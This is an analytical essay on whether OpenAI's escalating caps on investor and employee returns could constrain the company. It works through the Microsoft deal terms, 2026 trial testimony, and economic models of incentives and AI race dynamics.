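# Whether an Escalating Cap on Investor Returns Can Bind a Frontier AI Developer

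## What a return cap is, and the terms OpenAI set

A return cap is a limit on the total amount that an investor or employee may receive from a company. Once a holder reaches the limit, any further profit goes to someone else, usually a charity or another body with a public purpose. Ordinary shares have no such limit, so a shareholder keeps a claim on part of the company's earnings for as long as it has any.

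OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set the best-known return cap. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, founded to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, for the public's benefit. By 2017 the founders doubted that donations would ever cover the cost. In 2019 they set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and capped what those investors could earn. If AGI turned out to be as valuable as they hoped, most of the proceeds would go to the nonprofit.

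In 2023 OpenAI agreed with Microsoft, its largest outside investor, that part of the cap would grow by 20 percent a year from 2025. If the cap grows faster than the company's profits, investors may never reach it, and the charity could wait indefinitely for the profits above it. If profits grow faster than 20 percent a year, which is plausible for a leading AI company, the cap might still take effect. The outcome also depends on the contract's details.

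### A company that pays out $100

Suppose an investor puts $10 into a company under a 6x cap. The 6x is the *cap multiple*, the cap divided by the money invested, so this investor can receive at most $60. If the company distributes $100 over its life, the investor gets $60 and the nonprofit gets the other $40. That $40 is the *residual*, the amount left for the nonprofit once the company has paid every capped claim in full.

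Had the company distributed only $50, the investor would have taken all of it, and the cap would have made no difference to anyone.

If employees also hold a claim capped at $30 in total, the investor still gets $60 out of $100, the employees get $30, and the residual shrinks to $10. Each new capped claim raises the amount the company must pay out before the nonprofit receives anything, even though the investor's cap stays at 6x. The *payout order* is the sequence in which the company pays its claimants, and it matters most when there isn't enough to pay everyone in full. If the company distributes only $60 and the investor ranks first, the employees get nothing. If the two share in proportion to their caps, the investor gets $40 and the employees get $20. The nonprofit gets no residual either way.

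An *escalator* is a contract term that automatically raises the cap over time. With a 20 percent escalator, the investor's $60 cap becomes $72 after one increase, $86.40 after two and $103.68 after three. If we again leave out the employees and hold the payout at $100, the residual falls from $40 to $28, then to $13.60, then to nothing. To keep a residual, the company must have more to distribute each year that the investor goes unpaid.

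OpenAI's contracts call the dollar cap the *target redemption amount*. Redeeming a claim means paying it off, which ends it. The word "target" makes the cap sound like a goal, which has caused some confusion in the press, as with the Microsoft figures.

### Three limits that look similar

Utility regulators use price caps, which limit what a company may charge, usually by letting prices rise no faster than inflation minus a set percentage. A price cap lets customers keep money that would otherwise become profit. It does not limit what investors earn between price reviews, so a utility that cuts its costs faster than the regulator expected keeps the gain for a while. A return cap leaves prices alone and redirects profit after the company has made it.

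A profits tax is closer, since it also sends profit to a public purpose, but it takes a share of every dollar from the start. A return cap takes nothing up to a threshold and everything beyond it. The earlier example of the $10 investor with the $60 cap shows the difference, if we treat the whole payout as taxable for simplicity. On $100, a 40 percent tax and the cap both leave the investor $60 and give the public $40. On $50, the tax raises $20 and the cap raises nothing. On $1,000, the tax raises $400 and the cap raises $940. A return cap therefore gives the public little or nothing in an ordinary success but a great deal in an extreme one, which made it attractive to people who thought they might be building the most valuable technology in history.

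A cap on a revenue share limits a different kind of payment. Under a revenue share, one company owes another a percentage of its sales, even in years when it makes a loss. OpenAI has a revenue share with Microsoft that has its own cap. In news reports, this cap is easy to confuse with the cap on investor returns.

### The 2019 announcement

OpenAI (2019) introduced the cap on March 11, 2019, in a post by two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The cap applied to a new subsidiary, a limited partnership called OpenAI LP, with investors and employees as limited partners and the nonprofit's board in control. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment. OpenAI negotiated each limited partner's cap individually and in advance, and it expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as the work progressed. Returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

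The 100x cap applied to only one round, though many people read it as a company-wide rule. After that, OpenAI and the investor negotiated the cap. The post gave no dollar totals, but Brockman and Sutskever wrote that, if OpenAI succeeded, they expected to generate "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and employees. The design depended on that expectation, because a nonprofit that owns whatever is left after capped returns are paid does well only if the company earns far more than the sum of the caps.

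The University of Michigan invested $20 million in OpenAI with a target redemption amount of $2 billion, or 100x, according to a trial exhibit reported in The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*. The $2 billion was the most the stake could have paid under the cap. The article treats it as the stake's current value, but the shares that later replaced the stake have a separate value. The same list of early investors includes Khosla Ventures and a foundation of Reid Hoffman's, at $50 million each, a Y Combinator fund at $10 million, and the trust of Paul Buchheit at $3 million. Together with Michigan, they invested $133 million. If they all had the announced 100x cap, their returns were capped at a total of $13.3 billion.

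### Microsoft's three deals

Microsoft's terms came out in court. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it, sued in 2024, alleging that the founders had turned a charity into a business and that Microsoft had helped. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers decided which of Musk's claims could go to trial. Her ruling, published as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, opens with a factual background that she describes as undisputed unless noted. It includes these three investments (the multiples are simple division):

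| Date | Microsoft invested | Cap | Cap multiple | Escalator in the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20x | none mentioned |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6x | none mentioned |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6x | 20 percent a year from January 2025 |

Microsoft put in another $750 million in late 2024, for which the judge gave no cap.

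The multiples came down much as OpenAI had expected, from 100x in the first round to 20x for Microsoft's 2019 deal and 6x for its 2021 deal, and the 2023 deal kept the 6x. But the dollar amounts rose. Michigan's 100x came to $2 billion, while Microsoft's 6x in 2023 came to $60 billion, because the sum invested was 500 times larger. The nonprofit had to wait for investors to receive their capped returns in dollars, and that total kept rising despite the lower multiples. Five days before the 2019 announcement, Sam Altman, another co-founder, sent Musk a draft describing a company whose investors "should never expect a profit", but four months later Microsoft had rights to as much as $20 billion.

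Microsoft's three caps, of $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion, add up to $92 billion on $13 billion invested, or about 7x overall. The same total appeared in a January 2023 memo from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to its board, which came up at the trial in Oakland in May 2026. Because the totals match exactly, the memo's figure was almost certainly the sum of the caps, though GeekWire described it as a projected return and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) called it a goal. It is therefore weak evidence of what Microsoft expected to earn. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed the figure on the stand and added that the return could just as easily have been zero.

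### The total: about $275 billion

The nonprofit received the residual only after all capped claims had been paid, so the residual depended on their total. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the trial on May 7 that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay off all the target redemption amounts, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. That total included $6.08 billion for the nonprofit itself, which held a capped claim like any investor's in return for intellectual property that the agreement valued at $60.8 million. This was a 100x multiple, the same as the first-round investors got.

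Schizer was not a neutral witness, since Musk's lawyers had engaged him, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) noted, and the $275 billion figure rests on one reporter's account of his testimony. Two other pieces of evidence support it. The first is a deposition in which a witness speaking for OpenAI put the total cap "north of $250 billion", a phrase Gonzalez Rogers quoted in her ruling. She placed it in her account of the 2019 partnership, but the investor claims known from 2019 total about $33 billion. Unless employees already held most of the rest, the witness was probably describing the structure after the 2023 deal.

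The other check is to add up the claims one by one, which still requires a figure for the employees. Ithildin's *Sam Altman*, an unofficial dossier that cites the parties' pretrial statement, lists a $150 billion target redemption amount as of January 2023 for Aestas, the vehicle that held employees' interests.

| Claim | Cap |
|---|---|
| Employees, through Aestas | $150 billion |
| Microsoft, three deals | $92 billion |
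| First-round investors named above, if all at 100x | $13.3 billion |
| The nonprofit's own capped claim | $6.08 billion |
| Sum | about $261 billion |

That leaves about $14 billion for investors missing from the list, which is plausible, so the total of $275 billion looks about right. In the table, the 100x cap accounts for a small part of that total. Employees had by far the largest claim, and since they earned it by working there rather than buying in with cash, a cap multiple doesn't really apply to them.

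Schizer objected that the nonprofit's $6.08 billion was 2.22 percent of the total, while Microsoft's share was about 15 times as large. "Is Microsoft's contribution really [15 times] more important?" he asked. The question is fair for the first $275 billion, but the comparison leaves out the residual, which had no cap and belonged entirely to the nonprofit. Under the starting caps, the nonprofit would have received $6 billion of a $275 billion payout and roughly $731 billion of a $1 trillion payout. Whether this was a good bargain for the charity therefore depends on how likely the very large payouts were and how far the caps would have risen by the time they arrived. Schizer himself testified that the 20 percent increases would come out of the nonprofit's residual.

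One order of magnitude more than the $275 billion total is $2.75 trillion, and the founders' 2019 prediction of "orders" of magnitude implies a still larger figure.

### What did the 20 percent apply to?

The sources disagree about whether the 20 percent annual increase applied to all of Microsoft's investments. The ruling on FindLaw mentions it only for the January 2023 investment, from which Microsoft could redeem up to $60 billion "initially", with that sum rising each year from January 2025. On this reading, the $32 billion from the two earlier deals stayed fixed.

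At trial, the escalator seemed to cover more. Smith's memo had a footnote about a 20 percent annual increase from 2025, which GeekWire reported could roughly double the return within four years. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'* also applied the escalator to the full $92 billion. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo did the same in court, saying the increases would have more than doubled the $92 billion in under four years. Luciano-Adams reported that the $92 billion would rise by 20 percent a year and also be adjusted for inflation, which none of the others mentioned. In her account of the testimony, Schizer spoke of 20 percent increases "for investors", which sounds as if every investor's cap was growing.

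Four increases of 20 percent multiply a sum by about 2.07. Starting from the $275 billion total and ignoring inflation, the three readings give:

| What grows by 20 percent a year | Microsoft's cap after four increases | All capped claims after four increases |
|---|---|---|
| The $60 billion from 2023 | $156 billion | $339 billion |
| Microsoft's whole $92 billion | $191 billion | $374 billion |
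| Every holder's claim | $191 billion | $570 billion |

Molo's doubling is correct only if the whole $92 billion grows. If just the $60 billion grows, Microsoft's total is still slightly less than double after five increases and more than double after the sixth.

The ruling is better evidence than the news reports. Gonzalez Rogers was summarizing exhibits in writing, in a passage about undisputed facts, while the reporters were following live questions about a footnote (GeekWire by audio stream). Lawyers and journalists also had reason to simplify "part of the $92 billion" to "the $92 billion". But her description is only half a sentence long. The 2023 deal moved investors into a new company, OpenAI Global, LLC, and could have changed the terms of Microsoft's older claims in ways she had no need to mention. It is less clear what the inflation adjustment applied to. Perhaps it applied to the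 older claims and the 20 percent to the new one, which would explain why both appear in one footnote, but that is a guess.

The 2023 investment agreement would settle which reading is correct. The parties' joint stipulation, a list of 56 agreed facts that went into evidence on April 29, 2026, might too, since the catalogue of trial exhibits on Hugging Face describes it as covering the Microsoft rounds. Until someone checks the contract wording, the narrow reading, with 20 percent a year on $60 billion, is the safer one to reason from, though the parties may have agreed to one of the wider readings.

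The cap ended on October 28, 2025, when OpenAI replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares in a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. By then, at most one of the 20 percent increases had taken effect.

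## What it means for a cap to bind

OpenAI has removed its caps, so nobody will find out how much money they would have sent to the nonprofit. The caps may still have mattered during the six years they were in force, because a cap can change what people do long before it redirects any money.

A cap is *binding on payouts* when it diverts money that capped holders would otherwise have received. An accountant could check this afterwards from the company's distributions. A cap is *binding on incentives* when it lowers the expected reward from a decision someone is making now, and so can change the decision. This depends on what that person believes about the future, and a cap can bind in this way even if the company distributes nothing.

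The investor from earlier put in $10 under a $60 cap. Suppose that without the cap, this investor's share would have a 10 percent chance of being $1,000 and a 90 percent chance of being $20. The expected return is $118 without the cap and $24 with it. The cap removes about 80 percent of the investor's expected return, even though there is a 90 percent chance that it will never divert any money.

Now suppose the company could skip some safety testing, which would raise the chance of the $1,000 outcome from 10 to 12 percent and cost the investor an expected $5 in lawsuits. Without the cap, the extra two percentage points are worth $19.60, so the investor wants to skip the tests. The cap reduces that gain to 80 cents, so the investor would rather run them.

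The effect on incentives therefore depends on how much of the expected return lies above the cap. At a leading AI company, this could be most of it. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that most of the money OpenAI makes across its possible futures comes from profits above $1 trillion. This is his judgment, but the founders' 2019 forecast pointed the same way. A related proposal would have AI firms promise in advance to donate part of any extreme profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models AI races and finds that such a promise can influence firms even if it may never take effect, but only once they think they could plausibly build AI capable of transforming the economy.

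### Three test cases

Suppose a company capped its early investors' returns at 100x and then went bankrupt. The cap diverted no money, but it may still have affected incentives, depending on the odds people saw beforehand. If the investors saw a 1 percent chance of earning 1,000 times their money and otherwise expected nothing, the cap cut their expected return from 10x to 1x, which left little reason to invest. If they saw a 10 percent chance of 50x and otherwise expected nothing, the cap had no effect on them. To know which case applied, we would need evidence of what the investors believed, perhaps from their memos or the price they paid.

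OpenAI's caps in the autumn of 2024 were closer to the kind that everyone expects the company to lift. They were still legally in force while it was raising money, but Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (2024) reported that the valuation depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to renegotiate, probably at a lower valuation. The round closed in October at $6.6 billion. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't finish the change within two years. Fortune (2026) described the penalty instead as the investment turning into debt.

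Suppose the $10 investor thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the cap will be removed before the company pays out. The $1,000 outcome is then worth $906 on average, compared with $60 if the cap is sure to stay, so the cap has lost nearly all its influence over the investor's decisions. If the plan to remove it fell through, the cap would still bind on payouts, but it would have had little effect on the investor's earlier behavior.

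The 2024 investors evidently weren't that confident, or they wouldn't have needed an exit. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* infers that if investors were balking at the caps, they may have seen an appreciable chance of hitting them. OpenAI (2024) gave a different reason that December, saying that investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Both could be true. The investors' terms covered the whole restructuring, so it's hard to say how much of the threatened discount came from the cap.

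A cap's effect also depends on whether holders expect to escape it for free or to buy it out. If they must pay the nonprofit a fair price for the profits above the cap, removing it costs them about as much as keeping it. OpenAI's holders did give something up. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the nonprofit's stake after the October 2025 recapitalization at 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. But the nonprofit had also held other rights, including a capped claim of its own, so the value of its stake doesn't show what the cap was worth.

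The third case is a firm that caps its investors' returns but not its managers'. Suppose the investors reach their cap and the excess goes to charity as planned, while the executives hold ordinary shares with no limit. The cap binds on payouts, but the executives decide when to release a product and how long to test it, and their reward from extreme success hasn't changed. The cap can influence those decisions only indirectly, for instance if investors with nothing more to gain stop pressing for growth.

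OpenAI avoided the simplest version of this problem by capping employees' returns as well as investors'. But the nonprofit's board had final control. Under OpenAI's 2019 announcement, only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes, and only directors without stakes could vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Those directors had no returns to cap, so the cap could affect their decisions only through the people who put pressure on them.

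Microsoft had enough influence over OpenAI that a cap on its returns could plausibly have affected decisions, even though it had no seat on the board. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court filings, limited partners could vote on "Major Decisions" in proportion to the money they had put in. Microsoft had put in 85 percent, so it had an effective veto. In February 2021 Altman told Microsoft's team that he wanted to "make you all a bunch of money" as quickly as possible.

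### Amy Hood's email

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that the cap did much. On July 14, 2019, as the company prepared to invest its first $1 billion, she wrote to Nadella and other executives that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies. She was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", and called it Altman's decision. Outsiders couldn't make the same judgment because OpenAI was still declining to disclose the level of Microsoft's cap ten days later (Fortune, 2019).

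Microsoft's cap at that point was $20 billion, and Hood was presumably comparing it with companies' market values. If so, she doubted that the cap would affect payouts, since hardly any company gets big enough for such a cap to divert money. The cap could still have affected incentives, because even a small chance of a very large excess over the cap can matter, as it did for the $10 investor.

She also wrote in the email that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft's revenue from Azure, its cloud computing business, would far exceed any capped return. This point is more damaging to the cap as an incentive than her first. If she was right, Microsoft would still have wanted OpenAI to grow as fast as possible even if the cap had diverted every dollar above $20 billion.

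Later events have undercut her view of payouts. The October 2025 recapitalization left Microsoft with about 27 percent of a company valued at $500 billion, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. Its caps had started at a combined $92 billion, and even the broadest reading of the 20 percent escalator would have raised them only to about $110 billion by then (leaving out the $750 million it invested in late 2024). OpenAI might never have distributed as much as the valuation implied, but investors were by then pricing in profits well beyond Microsoft's caps.

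The evidence on Azure is mixed. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, testified that Microsoft had collected roughly $9.5 billion in revenue through the OpenAI relationship, which is less than it invested (Quartz, 2026). But OpenAI committed in 2025 to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft would need to keep about 37 percent of that as profit to match the original $92 billion, so Hood could still be right.

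Others have made her first point about the size of the cap. In *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Musk, asked at the trial whether capped investor profits were compatible with a nonprofit, replied that it depended on the cap, and that with a "super high" one OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point". The economist Luigi Zingales, on the Capitalisn't podcast episode *Profit or Purpose*, called 100x "almost infinite return". But how high a 100x cap is depends on the company's valuation when the investor bought in. Someone who invested at a $5 billion valuation would reach 100x at $500 billion, ignoring dilution from later share sales.

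### The argument for a cap, in four premises

The argument that a return cap will restrain an AI company can be written as four premises, each with an obvious objection.

1. *The people who decide care about returns above the cap.* Many of the largest investors mainly want something else, such as early access to technology. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11 percent ranked financial goals above strategic ones.
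2. *The cap takes those returns away.* A holder can profit from the same success through channels that the cap doesn't count, as Hood expected Microsoft to do with Azure. An executive can do so by owning part of a supplier.
3. *Profits can plausibly reach the cap.* Competition may keep any one company from earning that much. OpenAI argued in May 2025 that capped profits had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, and no longer did with many strong competitors, though a cap that nobody can reach costs investors nothing to keep.
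4. *The terms still hold when profits get there.* The closer profits come to the cap, the more its holders gain from removing it. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that "binding legal commitments" capped OpenAI's profits, a statement quoted in the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), and less than two and a half years later the caps were gone.

If all four are true, the people in charge gain less from extreme profits, so they have less reason to take risks in pursuit of them. The cap would have the same effect if they believed, even mistakenly, that profits could reach it and that its terms would hold.

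The objection about strategic investors is especially strong in AI. Weiss reports that deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7 percent of the capital invested in generative AI startups in 2023, through mid-October. These deals can also include ordinary venture funds, so the figure overstates the corporate investors' share, but it suggests that a cap aimed at purely financial investors would miss many of the companies that matter most. Weiss also cites reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which Altman held interests, including the fusion startup Helion. Even if such deals were on fair terms, they would make a person's wealth depend less on the capped claim.

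### Sharing wealth and restraining conduct

OpenAI's statements gave the cap two purposes, as Weiss points out. The 2019 announcement said the goal was for most of the value OpenAI created to benefit everyone. *Not for Private Gain* quotes Altman making the same case in 2020, when he said that a successful AGI company might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe" and that no single group of investors should have it. OpenAI's website later added a second purpose, to encourage investors and employees to balance "commerciality with safety and sustainability".

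A cap meant to share wealth has to bind on payouts. Whether the people in charge care about money doesn't matter, as long as the excess reaches the nonprofit. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), which proposed that companies promise in advance to donate extreme profits, was mainly this kind of plan. If the goal is instead to restrain conduct, the cap has to bind on incentives. The nonprofit may then never receive anything, because a cap that made the company cautious enough might keep its profits below the cap for good.

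The way a cap shares wealth can also weaken restraint. The money above OpenAI's caps would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled the company, so a board that wanted to fund a lot of good work had a reason to pursue extreme profits. This is less worrying than an owner with uncapped returns, because the directors couldn't keep the money, but raising money for a charity can still tempt a board to take risks.

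In April 2023, Ilya Sutskever said that OpenAI would become a nonprofit again once it had paid its obligations to investors and employees, according to Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023). Private claims would then no longer influence it. But if profits from AGI paid off the caps, this change would come only after OpenAI had built AGI, too late to affect how carefully it did so.

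Even a cap that does change incentives may push in the wrong direction. Weiss imagines a startup, Alpha, that its owners expect to sell for $100 million. Romeo and Juliette each own half, and only Romeo has a cap. Alpha's managers propose a safety feature with a 50 percent chance of raising the sale price to $120 million and a 50 percent chance of lowering it to $90 million, and either owner can veto it. Juliette expects to gain $2.5 million and approves. Romeo's interest depends on his cap:

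| Romeo's cap | His payout if the price rises | His payout if the price falls | Expected gain from approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | none |
| $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | –$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $60 million | $45 million | $2.5 million |

The $500 million cap doesn't bind in either sense. The $5 million cap always binds on payouts and leaves Romeo indifferent, so even a slight concern for the public would be enough for him to approve the safety feature. With the $50 million cap, he bears the loss if the price falls and gains nothing if it rises, which gives him a financial reason to veto the feature, though Juliette would approve it out of self-interest.

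## How a binding cap changes incentives

Romeo had a reason to veto the safety feature because his cap was close to his likely payout. The same arithmetic applies to a whole company. If *V* is everything the company will ever distribute, *C* is the sum of the caps, and the capped holders are paid first, they receive min(*V*, *C*), the smaller of the two, and the nonprofit gets the rest. The holders lose money when *V* falls below *C* and gain nothing more when it rises above *C*, so they dislike gambles whose gains lie above the cap.

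### A safe plan and a risky one

Suppose the capped holders are first in line for $275 billion, the total that OpenAI's caps started from in 2023. The company can choose a safe plan that yields $300 billion, or a risky plan with an even chance of yielding $1,000 billion or nothing. Ordinary shareholders who cared only about the average payoff would choose the risky plan, which yields $500 billion on average. The capped holders would prefer the safe plan, which pays them $275 billion. The risky plan pays them that amount only half the time, or $137.5 billion on average.

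A higher cap changes the answer:

| Total cap | Holders get from the safe plan | Holders get on average from the risky plan | Chance of success they would need to take the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $275 billion | $137.5 billion | 100 percent |
| $400 billion | $300 billion | $200 billion | 75 percent |
| $600 billion | $300 billion | $300 billion | 50 percent |
| $1,000 billion, or no cap | $300 billion | $500 billion | 30 percent |

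Uncapped owners would accept up to a 70 percent chance of losing everything, while holders capped at a total of $275 billion would accept no risk. At a $600 billion cap, holders are indifferent to the gamble, and above that they want it. If every claim grows at 20 percent a year, the total passes $600 billion in a little over four years. If only Microsoft's $60 billion claim grows at that rate, it takes a little over ten years.

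The nonprofit has the opposite financial incentive. With the $275 billion cap, it would get $25 billion from the safe plan and an average of $362.5 billion from the risky one. In this example, an average gain of $337.5 billion would tempt the board to chase extreme profits for the charity's sake.

### Where the restraint runs out

Below the cap, holders have the same incentives as any other owner. Suppose a slow plan yields $100 billion, and a faster one with less testing has a 90% chance of yielding $200 billion and otherwise yields nothing. Both payouts are under $275 billion, so the cap doesn't affect them, and holders prefer the fast plan because it yields $80 billion more on average. If failure would also do $1 trillion of damage to other people, the expected harm is $100 billion, which exceeds the holders' expected gain. The cap doesn't make holders bear any of that harm, which would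 take something like legal liability.

Most young companies are far below their caps. OpenAI had no product in 2019, so its investors could expect to keep the returns from nearly any success they could foresee in the next few years. A fixed cap also gives investors a reason to hurry, because money is worth more sooner. If they discount the future at 10 percent a year, receiving $275 billion now instead of next year is worth an extra $25 billion to them.

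Once the company's value approaches the cap, holders gain by raising the cap or by taking income in forms that it doesn't count. If the cap grows faster than their money could elsewhere, they also gain by delaying their payout. Investors valued OpenAI at roughly $852 billion by the time of the 2026 trial, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. If OpenAI distributed that much under its starting caps, $577 billion would go to the nonprofit. Holders would then gain as much as $577 billion from changing the terms, while a better product would earn them nothing more.

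### The comparison with debt

A capped claim that is paid first works much like a loan. The lender gets the full amount owed if the borrower has it, and otherwise gets whatever the borrower has. Economists have studied how loans affect the people running a company, and their results bear on the common worry that caps make everyone stop trying.

Innes (1990), in *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices*, considered an investor who funds an entrepreneur but can't control how hard the entrepreneur works. Limited liability means the investor can't punish failure beyond paying nothing, and the investor's payoff can't fall as earnings rise. If both sides are neutral about risk, the best contract under these conditions is debt. The entrepreneur gets nothing if earnings fall short of the debt and every dollar above it, which is the strongest reward for effort the conditions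 allow. Capping investors' returns therefore needn't weaken managers' effort and may strengthen it.

OpenAI's structure only partly matched Innes's model. Its investors held debt-like claims, but the money above their caps went to the nonprofit, and employees had caps of their own. We therefore can't conclude from Innes's result that OpenAI's staff would have kept working as hard as they neared their caps.

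*The form of incentive contracts* (2012) compares debt with a capped bonus, in which the worker's reward stops growing at some point. Debt is the better contract if incentives for effort matter most in the most favorable circumstances, and the capped bonus is better if they matter most in unfavorable ones. For an AI company, capping staff returns would do little harm if staff effort mainly turns a poor result into a decent one, and more if it turns a good result into an enormous one. Someone who wants the cap to restrain the company might not mind that harm, since reducing the effort spent on reaching extreme profits is part of the purpose.

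Debt also lets the borrower gamble with the lender's money. Povel and Raith (2004) study debt contracts where the manager chooses how risky the project is as well as how hard to work. If OpenAI had capped its investors and given the residual to its managers, the managers in the example above would have stood to gain $25 billion from the safe plan and $362.5 billion, on average, from the risky one. Innes's contract would have kept them working hard, but possibly on the wrong plan. This is a good reason to cap managers as well as investors, even if it reduces their effort.

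### Motives that a cap doesn't reach

All of this assumes that the people in charge care about money above the cap. Some have a lot at stake. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended a stake of about $30 billion at the trial (*Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*). That is equal to a fifth of the $150 billion cap that covered all employees together in January 2023.

But people also race to build AGI because they don't trust anyone else to do it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this motive with two rivals who compete to deploy AGI first, each believing that its own system is less likely to cause a catastrophe. The extra value of going first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", is the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the difference a developer sees between the two systems' chances of causing one. If a developer thinks its system is 90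 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 80 percent, and a catastrophe would cost it the equivalent of $20 trillion, the premium is $2 trillion.

A return cap does not change that sum. The premium also rises with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most worried about a catastrophe have the most reason to hurry. OpenAI was founded partly on this reasoning. In a 2015 email quoted in Not For Private Gain's open letter, Altman wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

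### Races in which developers share the gains

A developer that slows down in a race may lose the prize to a rival, so a cap's effect depends partly on whether rival developers have one too. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack modeled a race where every developer pledges part of the prize to good causes.

They started from an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each firm has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. *Enmity* measures how much a firm hates losing. At 0, a firm is as happy with a rival's victory as with its own, and at 1, it thinks losing is as bad as the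 disaster.

When firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety in equilibrium is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Now suppose the firms pledge half of the prize. The losers get some satisfaction from the winner's donations, so losing is less bad and every firm has more reason to be careful. The size of this effect depends on *donation enmity*, which is 0 if a firm values the donations as much as winning and 1 if it thinks them no better than disaster. At a donation enmity of 0.4, the pledge lowers effective enmity from 0.5 to about 0.31 and raises safety from 0.4 to 0.64. The winner gives up half of the prize but is much more likely to avoid disaster and benefit from the rest. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.51, counting the value it places on the donations.

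The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so each firm compares everyone joining with nobody joining. In the paper's base case, with two firms, the chance of disaster without a pledge is about 23 percent. Pledging the whole prize removes that risk, and firms are better off on average as long as their donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4. This limit rises when there are more competitors, when their capabilities are closer together, or when their enmity is greater. Firms are most willing to sign when the race is most dangerous, because they then gain the most from making it safe.

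The paper also argues that firms wouldn't want to leave the pledge after learning who was ahead, though the winner would prefer a weaker one. This seems too strong, because under the paper's own payoffs, a leader whose lead is larger than its enmity would choose full safety anyway, so the pledge costs it money without benefiting it. In the base case, a lead that large occurs in about 56 percent of races. Signing early can still benefit a firm on average, but the firm that earns extreme profits will often want to leave, and something other than self-interest has to hold it to the pledge.

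OpenAI's cap fits this model poorly. No rival had made a similar commitment. In the model, the pledge works because the losers like where the money goes, whereas OpenAI's returns above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Other labs would have found losing easier to accept only if they trusted that nonprofit to spend the money well.

Tan's model shows more starkly why it matters who gets the money. Suppose deploying AGI costs $1 trillion, it is 90 percent likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would cost each of the two rivals $20 trillion. A player that waits suffers a catastrophe as badly as one that deploys, so that cost doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. Each player therefore rushes to deploy once AGI is worth $1.1 trillion. But deployment is worthwhile for the leader only if AGI is worth more than $3.3 trillion, and for the two together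 only above $5.6 trillion. Tan calls the range where players rush at an expected loss the "suicide region".

If the winner had to give 40 percent of the prize to the loser, neither would rush unless AGI were worth at least $5.6 trillion. With an equal split, neither would rush at any value.

A cap that sends the excess to a charity does much less in this setting. The loser still gets nothing, so the leader still gains by going first whenever 90 percent of its capped prize exceeds the $1 trillion cost, which is true for any cap above about $1.1 trillion. Tan treats a windfall clause as a treaty that guarantees something to the player who comes second, and few return caps include such a guarantee.

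*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives more reason to think danger can deter racing. In its model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. If the danger is high enough, they can pause together without sharing profits, and if it is low, they race. The result differs from Tan's because Tan assumes the rival will deploy regardless, so waiting does not improve safety, whereas here both firms can slow down and lower the danger for both. The assumption that both can slow down seems closer to how labs release one model after another, while Tan's may better describe the last few weeks before a decisive breakthrough.

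The sharing can also happen earlier in the race. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), labs pool computing power and data through a broker, which charges a fee equal to the cost of the extra catastrophe risk from their faster progress. Cheating would shut a lab out of later deals, so labs have an immediate reason to behave honestly, whereas a return cap matters only if huge profits eventually arrive.

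In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs that each choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize. Gan sets the model up so that the labs spend half of their computing power on this research and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

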